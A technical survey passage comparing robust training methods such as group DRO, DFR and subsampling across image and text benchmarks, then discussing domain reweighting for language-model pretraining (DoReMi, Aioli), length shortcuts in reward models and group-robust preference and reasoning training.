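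The table shows accuracy on minority examples for ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. To make the comparison fair, Chew and Wang added the balanced dataset to the training data of the methods that do not retrain on it.

| Dataset | ERM | Subsampling | Group DRO | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 72.9% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 75.1% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
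| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 81.6% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

DAR did better than DFR on all six datasets tested, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. On Waterbirds, however, both retraining methods did worse than group DRO and subsampling. A network trained from scratch on fewer than 5,000 bird images probably has rather poor features, and neither method can improve the layers it leaves frozen. Attention also needs the two signals to be in different places. On digits whose colour was the shortcut, the signals overlapped completely and DAR did no better than DFR.

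## Benchmark comparisons of robust training methods

Most of the accuracies quoted so far come from papers that introduce one of the methods they compare, and researchers may well tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. A fairer test gives every method, including ERM, the same data, network and number of tuning attempts. Idrissi and colleagues ran such a test on a handful of methods and found that careful tuning explained much of the apparent gain of Just Train Twice. Larger comparisons have given mixed results for reweighting and group DRO, partly because they test different kinds of shift.

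### New domains and new group proportions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared 14 methods, including ERM and group DRO, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained each network on all domains but one and tested it on the remaining one. They tried 20 random combinations of settings per method. On average, no method beat ERM by more than one point.

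Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with ERM on *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. In one of them, Camelyon17, the task is to detect cancer in microscope images of tissue from a hospital that contributed no training data. They chose the training settings using images from yet another hospital. With hospitals as groups, group DRO reached 68% accuracy and ERM 70%, and both figures varied by more than 6 points between runs. On CivilComments, where the groups combine the toxicity label with mentions of demographic identities, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56% to 70%.

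The CivilComments groups all occur in training. Images from a new hospital, however, are not a mixture of images from the old hospitals, so no choice of group weights prepares a network for them. The DomainBed result is therefore weak evidence against group DRO in the cases it was designed for, where every test group also occurs in training.

### Which changes in proportions the methods help with

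*Change is Hard*, the comparison of 20 methods on 12 datasets by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, deals only with shifts between groups. The researchers describe an input by its core features $x_{\mathrm{core}}$ and an attribute $a$, such as the background, and split the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x_{\mathrm{core}}, a) = \frac{P(x_{\mathrm{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\mathrm{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\mathrm{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\mathrm{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

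The first factor is the evidence from the core features, the second is the evidence from the attribute, and the third is how common the label is. For a waterbird on land in the Waterbirds training set, the second factor favours the label "landbird" by about 19 to 1 and the third by 3.3 to 1, so the evidence from the core features would have to favour "waterbird" by more than 62 to 1 to outweigh them.

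Yang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift:

- *Spurious correlation*: the attribute predicts the label in training but not in the test data.
- *Attribute imbalance*: some attribute values are rare in training.
- *Class imbalance*: some labels are rare in training.
- *Attribute generalisation*: the test data contain attribute values that are missing from the training data.

The methods improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but hardly at all under the other two. The formula suggests that balancing the groups helps by correcting the second and third factors. But if an attribute value is equally rare in every class, it favours no label, so the network has no shortcut to unlearn. The network has few examples with that value, and weighting cannot add more.

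Methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in their worst class, where precision is the share of predictions of a class that are correct. A network that predicts a rare class more readily finds more of its members but also produces more false positives.

### Text from several sources

Tan and colleagues tested what they call *provenance shift*, a change in the relation between a text's source and its label, as in their example of clinical notes from two sites.

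Their main experiments used three datasets with two sources each. In training, 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of those from the other had the positive label. The shifted test data reversed these shares, while each source and each label still made up half of the texts. The researchers tried 16 random combinations of settings per method and dataset, chose the best by worst-group validation accuracy, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The table shows average worst-group accuracy after the reversal for some of the methods.

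| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Upsampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Subsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 85% | 35% | 58% | 60% |
| Just Train Twice | 87% | 38% | 49% | 58% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |

Upsampling and subsampling, which remove the correlation from the training data, did best. Judging by the spread between seeds, their advantage over ERM is roughly 2.5 to 3 standard errors on each dataset. Even so, 47% on the mortality task is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Group DRO was no better than ERM. The researchers found much the same pattern when the attribute was sex, race or text genre instead of source.

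The groups behind these figures are probably the sources alone or the labels alone. They cannot be the usual combinations of label and source. Accuracy within a combination does not depend on how common it is, but worst-group accuracy in these experiments changed steadily as the researchers varied the proportions. If the toolkit's version of group DRO also treats each source as one group, as DomainBed's does, its failure is unsurprising, because the reversal changes what each source contains.

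Such groups would also make the choice of settings less reliable. On validation data with the training proportions, a classifier that uses only the source is right 80% of the time for both sources and both labels. It would beat a classifier that uses the content and is right 75% of the time everywhere, even though the source-only classifier's accuracy drops to 20% after the reversal. Tan and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy under the training proportions poorly predicted worst-group accuracy after the reversal. Early stopping did not solve the problem for ERM either, because its accuracy on the reversed data stayed well below its accuracy under the training proportions throughout training.

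The researchers recommend testing a classifier under a range of proportions before using it, because worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with their measure of the shift. This is expected if the groups are sources, since accuracy within a source is the average of its accuracies on positive and negative texts, weighted by their shares. A practitioner could therefore measure accuracy once for each combination of source and label, then calculate accuracy for any proportions, provided the texts within each combination stay similar.

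### Images with very small minority groups

Tan and colleagues had thousands of texts available. Bender and colleagues and the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* mostly used 1,000 images per dataset, with a shortcut that matched the label in 98% of them. Both image studies gave group DRO and deep feature reweighting (DFR) the true group labels.

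The reproducibility study compared them with three methods based on explanations of a network's predictions. P-ClArC estimates and removes the direction in the hidden features that corresponds to the shortcut, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), by Bender and colleagues, adds altered images to the training data.

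The study used five image tasks, four of them in two versions, one with the correlation in both classes and one with the shortcut evenly distributed in one class. This gave nine datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 with ERM from random starting parameters and then applied every method to that same biased network. The table averages the published results over the nine datasets.

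| Method | Average of the four group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Group DRO more than doubled worst-group accuracy, but the result varied widely between datasets. On hair colour in CelebA, it raised average group accuracy by only 0.3 points in one version and 1.0 in the other.

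The low figures are probably due in part to the order of training. Most of the ERM networks had already fitted all their training images, so group DRO started with losses close to zero and often needed several hundred epochs. Training with group DRO from the beginning, when the losses are still large, might have worked better.

DFR had the same problem more severely. To give every method the same data, its last layer was retrained on a balanced subset of the original training images instead of new ones. This subset usually contained only 32 images, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly. The exception was a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which a network can use size as a shortcut for predicting maturity. There the subset had 93 images per group, the network classified 81.6% of them correctly before retraining, and DFR raised average group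 accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%.

CFKD performed best overall, but it had the advantage of a teacher trained on balanced data, which the other methods lacked. Bender and colleagues found that CFKD improved accuracy even when there was no correlation, and inferred that the teacher had passed on knowledge about other, unknown shortcuts. However, CFKD gained nothing on the version of the tissue images with the correlation in only one class, while DFR and group DRO each gained about 6 points.

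The two studies do not independently confirm each other, because Bender and Ole Delzer worked on both, and the group DRO results on the five datasets the studies share are identical to the decimal.

In tests by Bender and colleagues, DFR's accuracy fell sharply when correlations were stronger. None of these comparisons tested several known shortcuts at once. With a second, independent shortcut of the same strength, there would be almost none of the 800 training images in which both shortcuts pointed to the wrong label.

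### Looking for groups without labels

When the researchers in the reproducibility study tried to infer the groups from heatmaps, they found no usable grouping for four of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked on the other five, so they marked out the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They already knew what the shortcut was, and doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same clusters.

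The clusters sometimes reflected a different cue from the one the researchers were looking for. In the tissue images, a few pictures from one hospital had a black bar across them, and by chance all of these were in the same class. The bar stood out more than the difference in staining colour. In CelebA, the images often separated by background colour instead of gender. These cues may have been additional shortcuts, but without labels for them the researchers could not check whether removing them would help.

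### How the selection criterion changes the ranking

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using held-out data from the training domains, each training domain in turn after leaving it out of training, or data from the test domain. The choice mattered a great deal on a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label, with the correlation reversed in one domain. ERM, group DRO and invariant risk minimisation, which trains a model to use features that work equally well in every domain, were within a point of each other when settings were chosen on the training domains. When settings were chosen on the test domain, invariant risk minimisation was about 10 points ahead of ERM, and group DRO about 3. Access to the test domain is unrealistic, so the larger gains mainly show what the methods could achieve with the right settings.

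Tuning every method equally can still bias a comparison when the validation groups are tiny, because a method with more settings has more chances to do well on them by luck. In the reproducibility study, the researchers tuned only the penalty strength for group DRO, which they think helped make its results more consistent.

RR-ClArC required a much larger search. On the follicle images with inferred groups, picking the network with the best validation result was about as good as picking one at random. On the same images with true groups, P-ClArC reached 76.6%, but changing one of its settings would have given 81.1%. Group DRO reached 79.2%, so whether P-ClArC scores above or below it depends on a setting that could not be determined from the validation data.

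The ranking also depends on the metric. Averaged over the nine datasets, P-ClArC is 4 points ahead of group DRO in average group accuracy but half a point behind in worst-group accuracy. The researchers selected networks by average group accuracy, which disadvantages group DRO because that method targets the worst group.

### Pretraining, random variation and small test groups

The size of a reported gain also depends on the network a method starts from. Bender and colleagues repeated their test on tissue images with UNI, a large network pretrained on pathology images. The table shows average group accuracy.

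| Network | ERM | DFR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 55.3% | 71.9% | 16.6 |
| UNI, fine-tuned | 67.9% | 68.3% | 0.4 |
| UNI, frozen with a new last layer | 70.6% | 73.6% | 3.0 |

DFR had less to correct in the pretrained network. Its large gain with the ResNet-18 mostly made up for a poor starting point, and final accuracy was still lower than with the frozen version of UNI. Pretraining can also reverse the ranking of two methods. On Waterbirds, DFR is slightly ahead of group DRO with pretrained networks, but behind it in the results of Chew and Wang, who trained from scratch.

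Random variation is harder to judge because neither of the two studies with small image datasets reports how much the results vary between seeds. Their DFR results give some indication. DFR reached 71.9% on the tissue images and 77.5% on hair colour in one study, but 63.2% and 73.1% in the other, although the uncorrected networks had the same accuracy in both studies on each dataset. Neither study explains these differences, which are larger than the 2.5-point average difference between DFR and group DRO.

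Small test groups add uncertainty. In the reproducibility study, the CelebA test set has more than 20,000 images, but only 165 show blond men. In one version, Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy from 40.6% to 43.0%, a difference of four images, and each figure has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. On the follicle images, four of the five methods have a worst-group accuracy of exactly 66.7%, probably because the smallest group contains very few of the roughly 150 test images.

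## Reweighting and DRO in language models

The zero-loss argument applies only to a model that can reach zero loss on every training example. An image classifier often can, because each training photograph has only one label. A language model learns to predict the next word, and the same opening words can continue in many ways, so its loss normally stays well above zero. Lowering the loss on one domain in the training text, such as news, reviews or computer code, can then raise it on another, so the weights affect the outcome.

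Suppose a corpus is 90% news and 10% reviews, with 1,000 equally likely news sentences and 10 equally likely review sentences. A model that gives reviews total probability $q$ has a loss of $\log(10/q)$ on reviews and $\log(1000/(1-q))$ on news. If reviews have weight $w$ and news has weight $1-w$, the weighted loss is lowest at $q = w$. Unweighted training therefore leads to $q = 0.1$ and equal weights to $q = 0.5$, however long training lasts. In longer passages, the earlier words reveal the domain, so the domains compete mainly for the model's capacity and training time.

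A large model could still memorise its corpus, because most long passages occur only once. But pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, passes over most documents only once or a few times. The loss on a document the model has not seen estimates its test loss, so it includes the differences between groups that disappear from the training loss of a network that fits all its training data.

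The zero-loss argument applies again to fine-tuning for many epochs on a small labelled dataset, as in the earlier BERT experiments, where the effect of the instance weights faded.

Researchers use these methods on language models either to make performance more even across domains or groups of users, or to reduce reliance on a spurious cue. Success at the first is not evidence of success at the second, because a model could have an equally low loss on fiction and news while treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction in both.

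### Topics and baselines

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained language models on mixtures of Yelp reviews and newswire text and tested them on reviews alone. *Perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per word, was 32 for a model trained only on reviews, but 43 when 90% of the training sentences were news.

The number of different reviews was the same in both cases. But all models trained for the same number of batches, so the second model saw reviews only a tenth as often. Too little training on reviews may therefore explain some of the increase.

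Their method, *topic CVaR*, sorts the sentences into ten topics by their vocabulary and applies CVaR to topics instead of single sentences. It minimises

$$\sup_{p}\ \sum_z p(z)\,\big[L_z(\theta) - H_z\big] \quad \text{such that} \quad p(z) \le \frac{p_{\mathrm{train}}(z)}{\alpha} \ \text{ for every topic } z,$$

where $L_z$ is the model's average loss on topic $z$. The baseline $H_z$ is the topic's entropy, the lowest average loss that any model could reach on that topic alone.

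The baseline is necessary because some topics are harder to predict than others. In the example with 1,000 news sentences and 10 review sentences, DRO without a baseline makes the two losses equal, which happens when reviews get a probability of $q = 1/101$, or about 1%. This is less than the 10% they get from ordinary training. DRO favours news because its loss is high, but that loss is high mostly because there are so many possible news sentences. Subtracting a baseline of $\log 1000$ from the news loss and $\log 10$ from the review loss makes DRO give each topic a probability of 50%.

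Nobody knows the true entropies of real topics, so Oren and colleagues estimated them with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. An error that is the same for every topic doesn't change the topics' weights. But if the simple model overestimates one topic's entropy by more than the others', DRO gives that topic too little weight.

When reviews made up 10% of the training data, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half of the increase caused by the news text in the training data. It also lowered perplexity on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, by 4 points. Removing the baseline made the method less robust when reviews were rare. Without topics, perplexity rose above 80 because the worst-case group could consist entirely of garbled sentences.

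### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose a training mixture for a much larger model. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small *reference model* in the ordinary way on a default mixture of domains.
2. Train a *proxy model* of the same size with group DRO, where the loss for each domain is its *excess loss*. This is the average amount by which the proxy's loss on a token (a word or part of a word) exceeds the reference model's, counting negative differences as zero.
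3. Average the domain weights over all the steps of the proxy's training. Discard the proxy, and train the large model on data sampled in these proportions.

A domain gets more weight if the reference model predicts it well and the proxy model does not yet, which suggests that the proxy can still learn from it.

On the Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains, DoReMi used reference and proxy models with 280 million parameters each and a final model with 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed for the large one. DoReMi raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the share of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mixture. The model reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.

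Loss fell in all 22 domains, including those that DoReMi had nearly removed. Xie and colleagues suggest that very easy and very hard domains need few examples, and that what the model learns from the other domains carries over to them. The average loss per token across domains fell from 1.64 to 1.40, and the loss in the worst domain fell from 1.71 to 1.46, so the gap between the two hardly changed.

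Group DRO directly trains only the proxy model, whose results are less encouraging. The table compares the proxy with models of the same size trained on the default mixture and on the DoReMi mixture.

| Model | 280M: average loss | 280M: domains improved | 1B: average loss | 1B: domains improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default mixture | 2.32 | – | 1.87 | – |
| Proxy, weighted loss | 2.27 | 19 of 22 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |
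| DoReMi mixture, sampled | 2.13 | 22 of 22 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |

At 1 billion parameters, the proxy was worse than the default model in every domain. The zero-loss argument cannot explain this, because the losses are far from zero. Xie and colleagues suspect that the problem is multiplying losses by the weights instead of sampling data in proportion to the weights. The weights also depend on the proxy as well as on the data. The 1-billion-parameter proxy produced a different mixture from the smaller proxy, favouring another collection of web pages. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on that mixture had an average loss of 1.54, which was better than the default but clearly worse than the 1.40 obtained with the smaller proxy's mixture.

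### Later tests of data mixing

A simple mixture is a stronger baseline than DoReMi's original results might suggest. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of text sources. Each existing method they tested did worse on at least one combination than *stratified sampling*, which draws equally from every source. The gap was as large as 6.9 points of perplexity.

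Chen and colleagues analysed the relationship that four methods, including DoReMi, assume between the data mixture and the losses. The general form of these relationships fitted the data well, but the methods often set the parameters inaccurately. DoReMi, for example, treats the loss in each domain as if it depended only on training data from that domain, although its own results on the Pile suggest that training on one domain can lower the loss in others. Chen and colleagues' own method, Aioli, estimates these cross-domain effects during training. It beat stratified sampling on all six combinations, but only by 0.27 points on average.

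*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compares two versions of DoReMi, "proportional" and "uniform", with the sampling scheme of the OLMo language models. The names presumably refer to the mixture used for the reference model. At the largest training budget, the loss on mathematics problems was 1.18 for the OLMo scheme, 1.47 for the proportional version and 2.42 for the uniform one. The OLMo scheme also had the lowest loss on three of the other four tests and nearly tied with the proportional version on translation. The large difference between the two versions suggests that DoReMi needs a reasonably good default mixture in its first step.

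In a smaller comparison, *DataFlex* (2026) reports that DoReMi and a competing method, ODM, both improved on a fixed mixture on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions. But their best scores were about 26%, and guessing gives 25%, so these gains are almost useless for judging what the models learned. Loss is more informative. DoReMi had the lowest overall loss with the smaller of two training sets, and ODM had the lowest with the larger.

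Other mixing methods have moved away from minimising the worst domain's loss. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) describes RegMix as training small models on many random mixtures, fitting a regression that predicts performance from the mixture, and picking the mixture with the best prediction. Nemotron-CLIMB itself optimises the mixture for chosen tasks, which can work well for those tasks but does not protect domains they do not cover.

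Researchers still have not agreed on a method for mixing training data. *Olmix* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, finds that existing methods differ on basic design choices, often without justification, and do not address practical matters such as limited data. Most are also designed for a fixed set of domains, whereas developers keep adding and revising datasets. Over five such revisions, reusing parts of earlier mixtures worked as well as recomputing the whole mixture each time and needed 74% less computation. Reuse also improved performance on downstream tasks by 11.6% over training without mixing.

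### What happens when data repeat

Sampling a small domain more often means repeating its documents. One simple safeguard is UniMax sampling, described in *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), which weights all sources equally but limits how many times the model may train on each.

*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) measured how repetition changes the best mixture of training data. They combined WikiText, about 117 million tokens from good Wikipedia articles, with a web crawl large enough that no page repeated. For each training length, they tried many mixtures and chose the one with the lowest loss on new WikiText articles.

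Judging by their figures, a model with 1.17 billion parameters did best on pure WikiText when trained on 232 million tokens, or about two passes. At 3.74 billion tokens, the best share of WikiText was 15%, or about five passes over it. A model with 30 million parameters did best with about 24 passes. Larger models evidently gain less from repeated text and start to overfit sooner.

Choosing the data mixture from a short trial run can therefore give a scarce source far too large a share. Zhou and colleagues correct this by shrinking every source in the trial by the same factor as the training length, so that each document repeats as often as it will in the full run. With a sixteenth of the tokens, this reduced the error in the predicted share from 85 percentage points to 10 for the largest model. It did not help the smallest model, which had too few different articles left to learn from.

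The weights still affected the loss at the longest training length. In an experiment with a 757-million-parameter model and two scarce sources, the loss was 2.77 when each scarce source made up 17.5% of the data and 2.85 when each made up 7.5%. Repeated runs of other configurations differed by less than 0.01. However, the better mixture repeated the scarce sources only about six times, far fewer than a long fine-tuning run repeats its labelled examples.

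These experiments show how the best mixture changes with repetition. They do not separately test whether a given set of weights has less effect over more epochs, and neither do the experiments by Oren and colleagues or Xie and colleagues. Byrd and Lipton's BERT experiment provides more direct evidence, though it used a small labelled dataset.

### Answer length in reward models

After pretraining, developers often train language models on human preferences. A *reward model* assigns a score to each answer and learns from pairs in which a person preferred one answer to the other. It usually uses the logistic loss, where the margin is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score.

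A reward model can learn to use answer length as a shortcut. Suppose the longer answer is preferred in 70% of 10,000 pairs. A model that uses only length can then be right on those 70%, but it is wrong on all of the other 3,000 pairs. Inverse-frequency weights of 0.71 for the majority and 1.67 for the minority would reduce its weighted accuracy to 50%. A program can assign pairs to the two groups by counting words, so the groups need no human labelling.

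People may prefer longer answers partly because they contain more useful information. Equal group weights treat the whole correlation between length and preference as spurious, and may teach the reward model to undervalue thorough answers. If the model is large enough to rank every training pair correctly, long training could also weaken the effect of the weights, as it does in other classifiers. A proper test would measure accuracy separately on new pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

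Bai and colleagues weighted the reward model's loss differently for helpfulness and harmlessness, as cited in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Weighting by topic in this way can balance the two goals, but a preference for long answers could persist within both.

### Preferences of different groups

Ramesh and colleagues wanted a language model to reflect the preferences of several groups of people, including the group it serves worst. They built on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Let $h$ be the increase in the preferred answer's log-probability during training, minus the increase in the rejected answer's. DPO's loss is $\log(1+e^{-\beta h})$, where $\beta$ is a constant. The group-robust version adds the group's name to the prompt and minimises the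 average loss of whichever group has the highest average loss.

They also made a robust version of *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

This loss stops $h$ from growing without limit. But if a model can reach the target value $1/(2\beta)$ on every pair, the zero-loss argument applies.

In the simulations, a model with four parameters could not fit all 300 preference pairs, so the weights continued to influence the fit. The robust methods had a lower worst-group loss than both ordinary training and inverse-frequency weighting. The advantage over inverse-frequency weighting was largest when one group's preferences were also harder to learn, because fixed weights correct only for group size.

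The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated each country's most popular answer to a question as the preferred one and a random alternative as the rejected one. Robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO, averaged over five runs, and its losses varied less across countries.

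The method gave most weight to the second and fifth groups, which were already the hardest for the model before preference training. If the groups follow the order in which Ramesh and colleagues list the countries, the fifth is Japan, which had the most data, so inverse-frequency weights would have reduced its influence. The experiment measures how evenly the model reflects national opinion and does not test for a spurious cue. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

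### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Language models can also learn to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. A common algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation*, samples several answers to the same problem and standardises their rewards:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_j$ more likely and those with a negative $A_j$ less likely. The "group" in the name is the set of answers to one problem.

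Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group problems by how often the model has recently solved them, and update the groups as the model improves. They test two methods separately. Prompt-GDRO multiplies $A_j$ by a weight that grows with the group's average training loss. Rollout-GDRO changes how many answers the model generates per problem while keeping the average at four. In their analysis, the recommended number is proportional to the square root of the variance, so a group with four times the variance gets twice as many answers.

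If all the answers to a problem get the same reward, every $A_j$ is zero and no weight can change that, much as in the zero-loss argument. Generating more answers can help with hard problems because it makes identical rewards less likely. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, all the rewards are the same in 81% of samples of four answers, but in only 44% of samples of 16.

The experiments used three sizes of the Qwen3 model, trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table shows how often at least one of eight answers was correct on the test benchmarks.

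| Model size | Ordinary training | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

Both methods gained 5 to 7 percentage points at every size. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. In a separate test on the MATH benchmark, Prompt-GDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 33.9% to 39.6%, while a version with class-based groups reached 37.7%.

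It is less clear that Prompt-GDRO works by emphasising the hardest problems. Because the standardised rewards for each problem add up to zero, the average loss just after the model generates its answers is zero for easy and hard problems alike, apart from a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Differences appear only as training changes the model. This may be why most of the weight went to groups 6 to 8, which, judging by their numbering, contain problems with estimated success rates of 60% to 90%.

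These results measure how well models solve problems, including difficult ones, not how much they rely on a cue. A misleading cue would probably lower the success rate on problems that contain it, but the method would group those problems with ones that are hard for other reasons. For the tool-using agents in *Spurious Tool Use*, for example, the method could group mathematical questions that have the misleading formatting with questions that are simply difficult.
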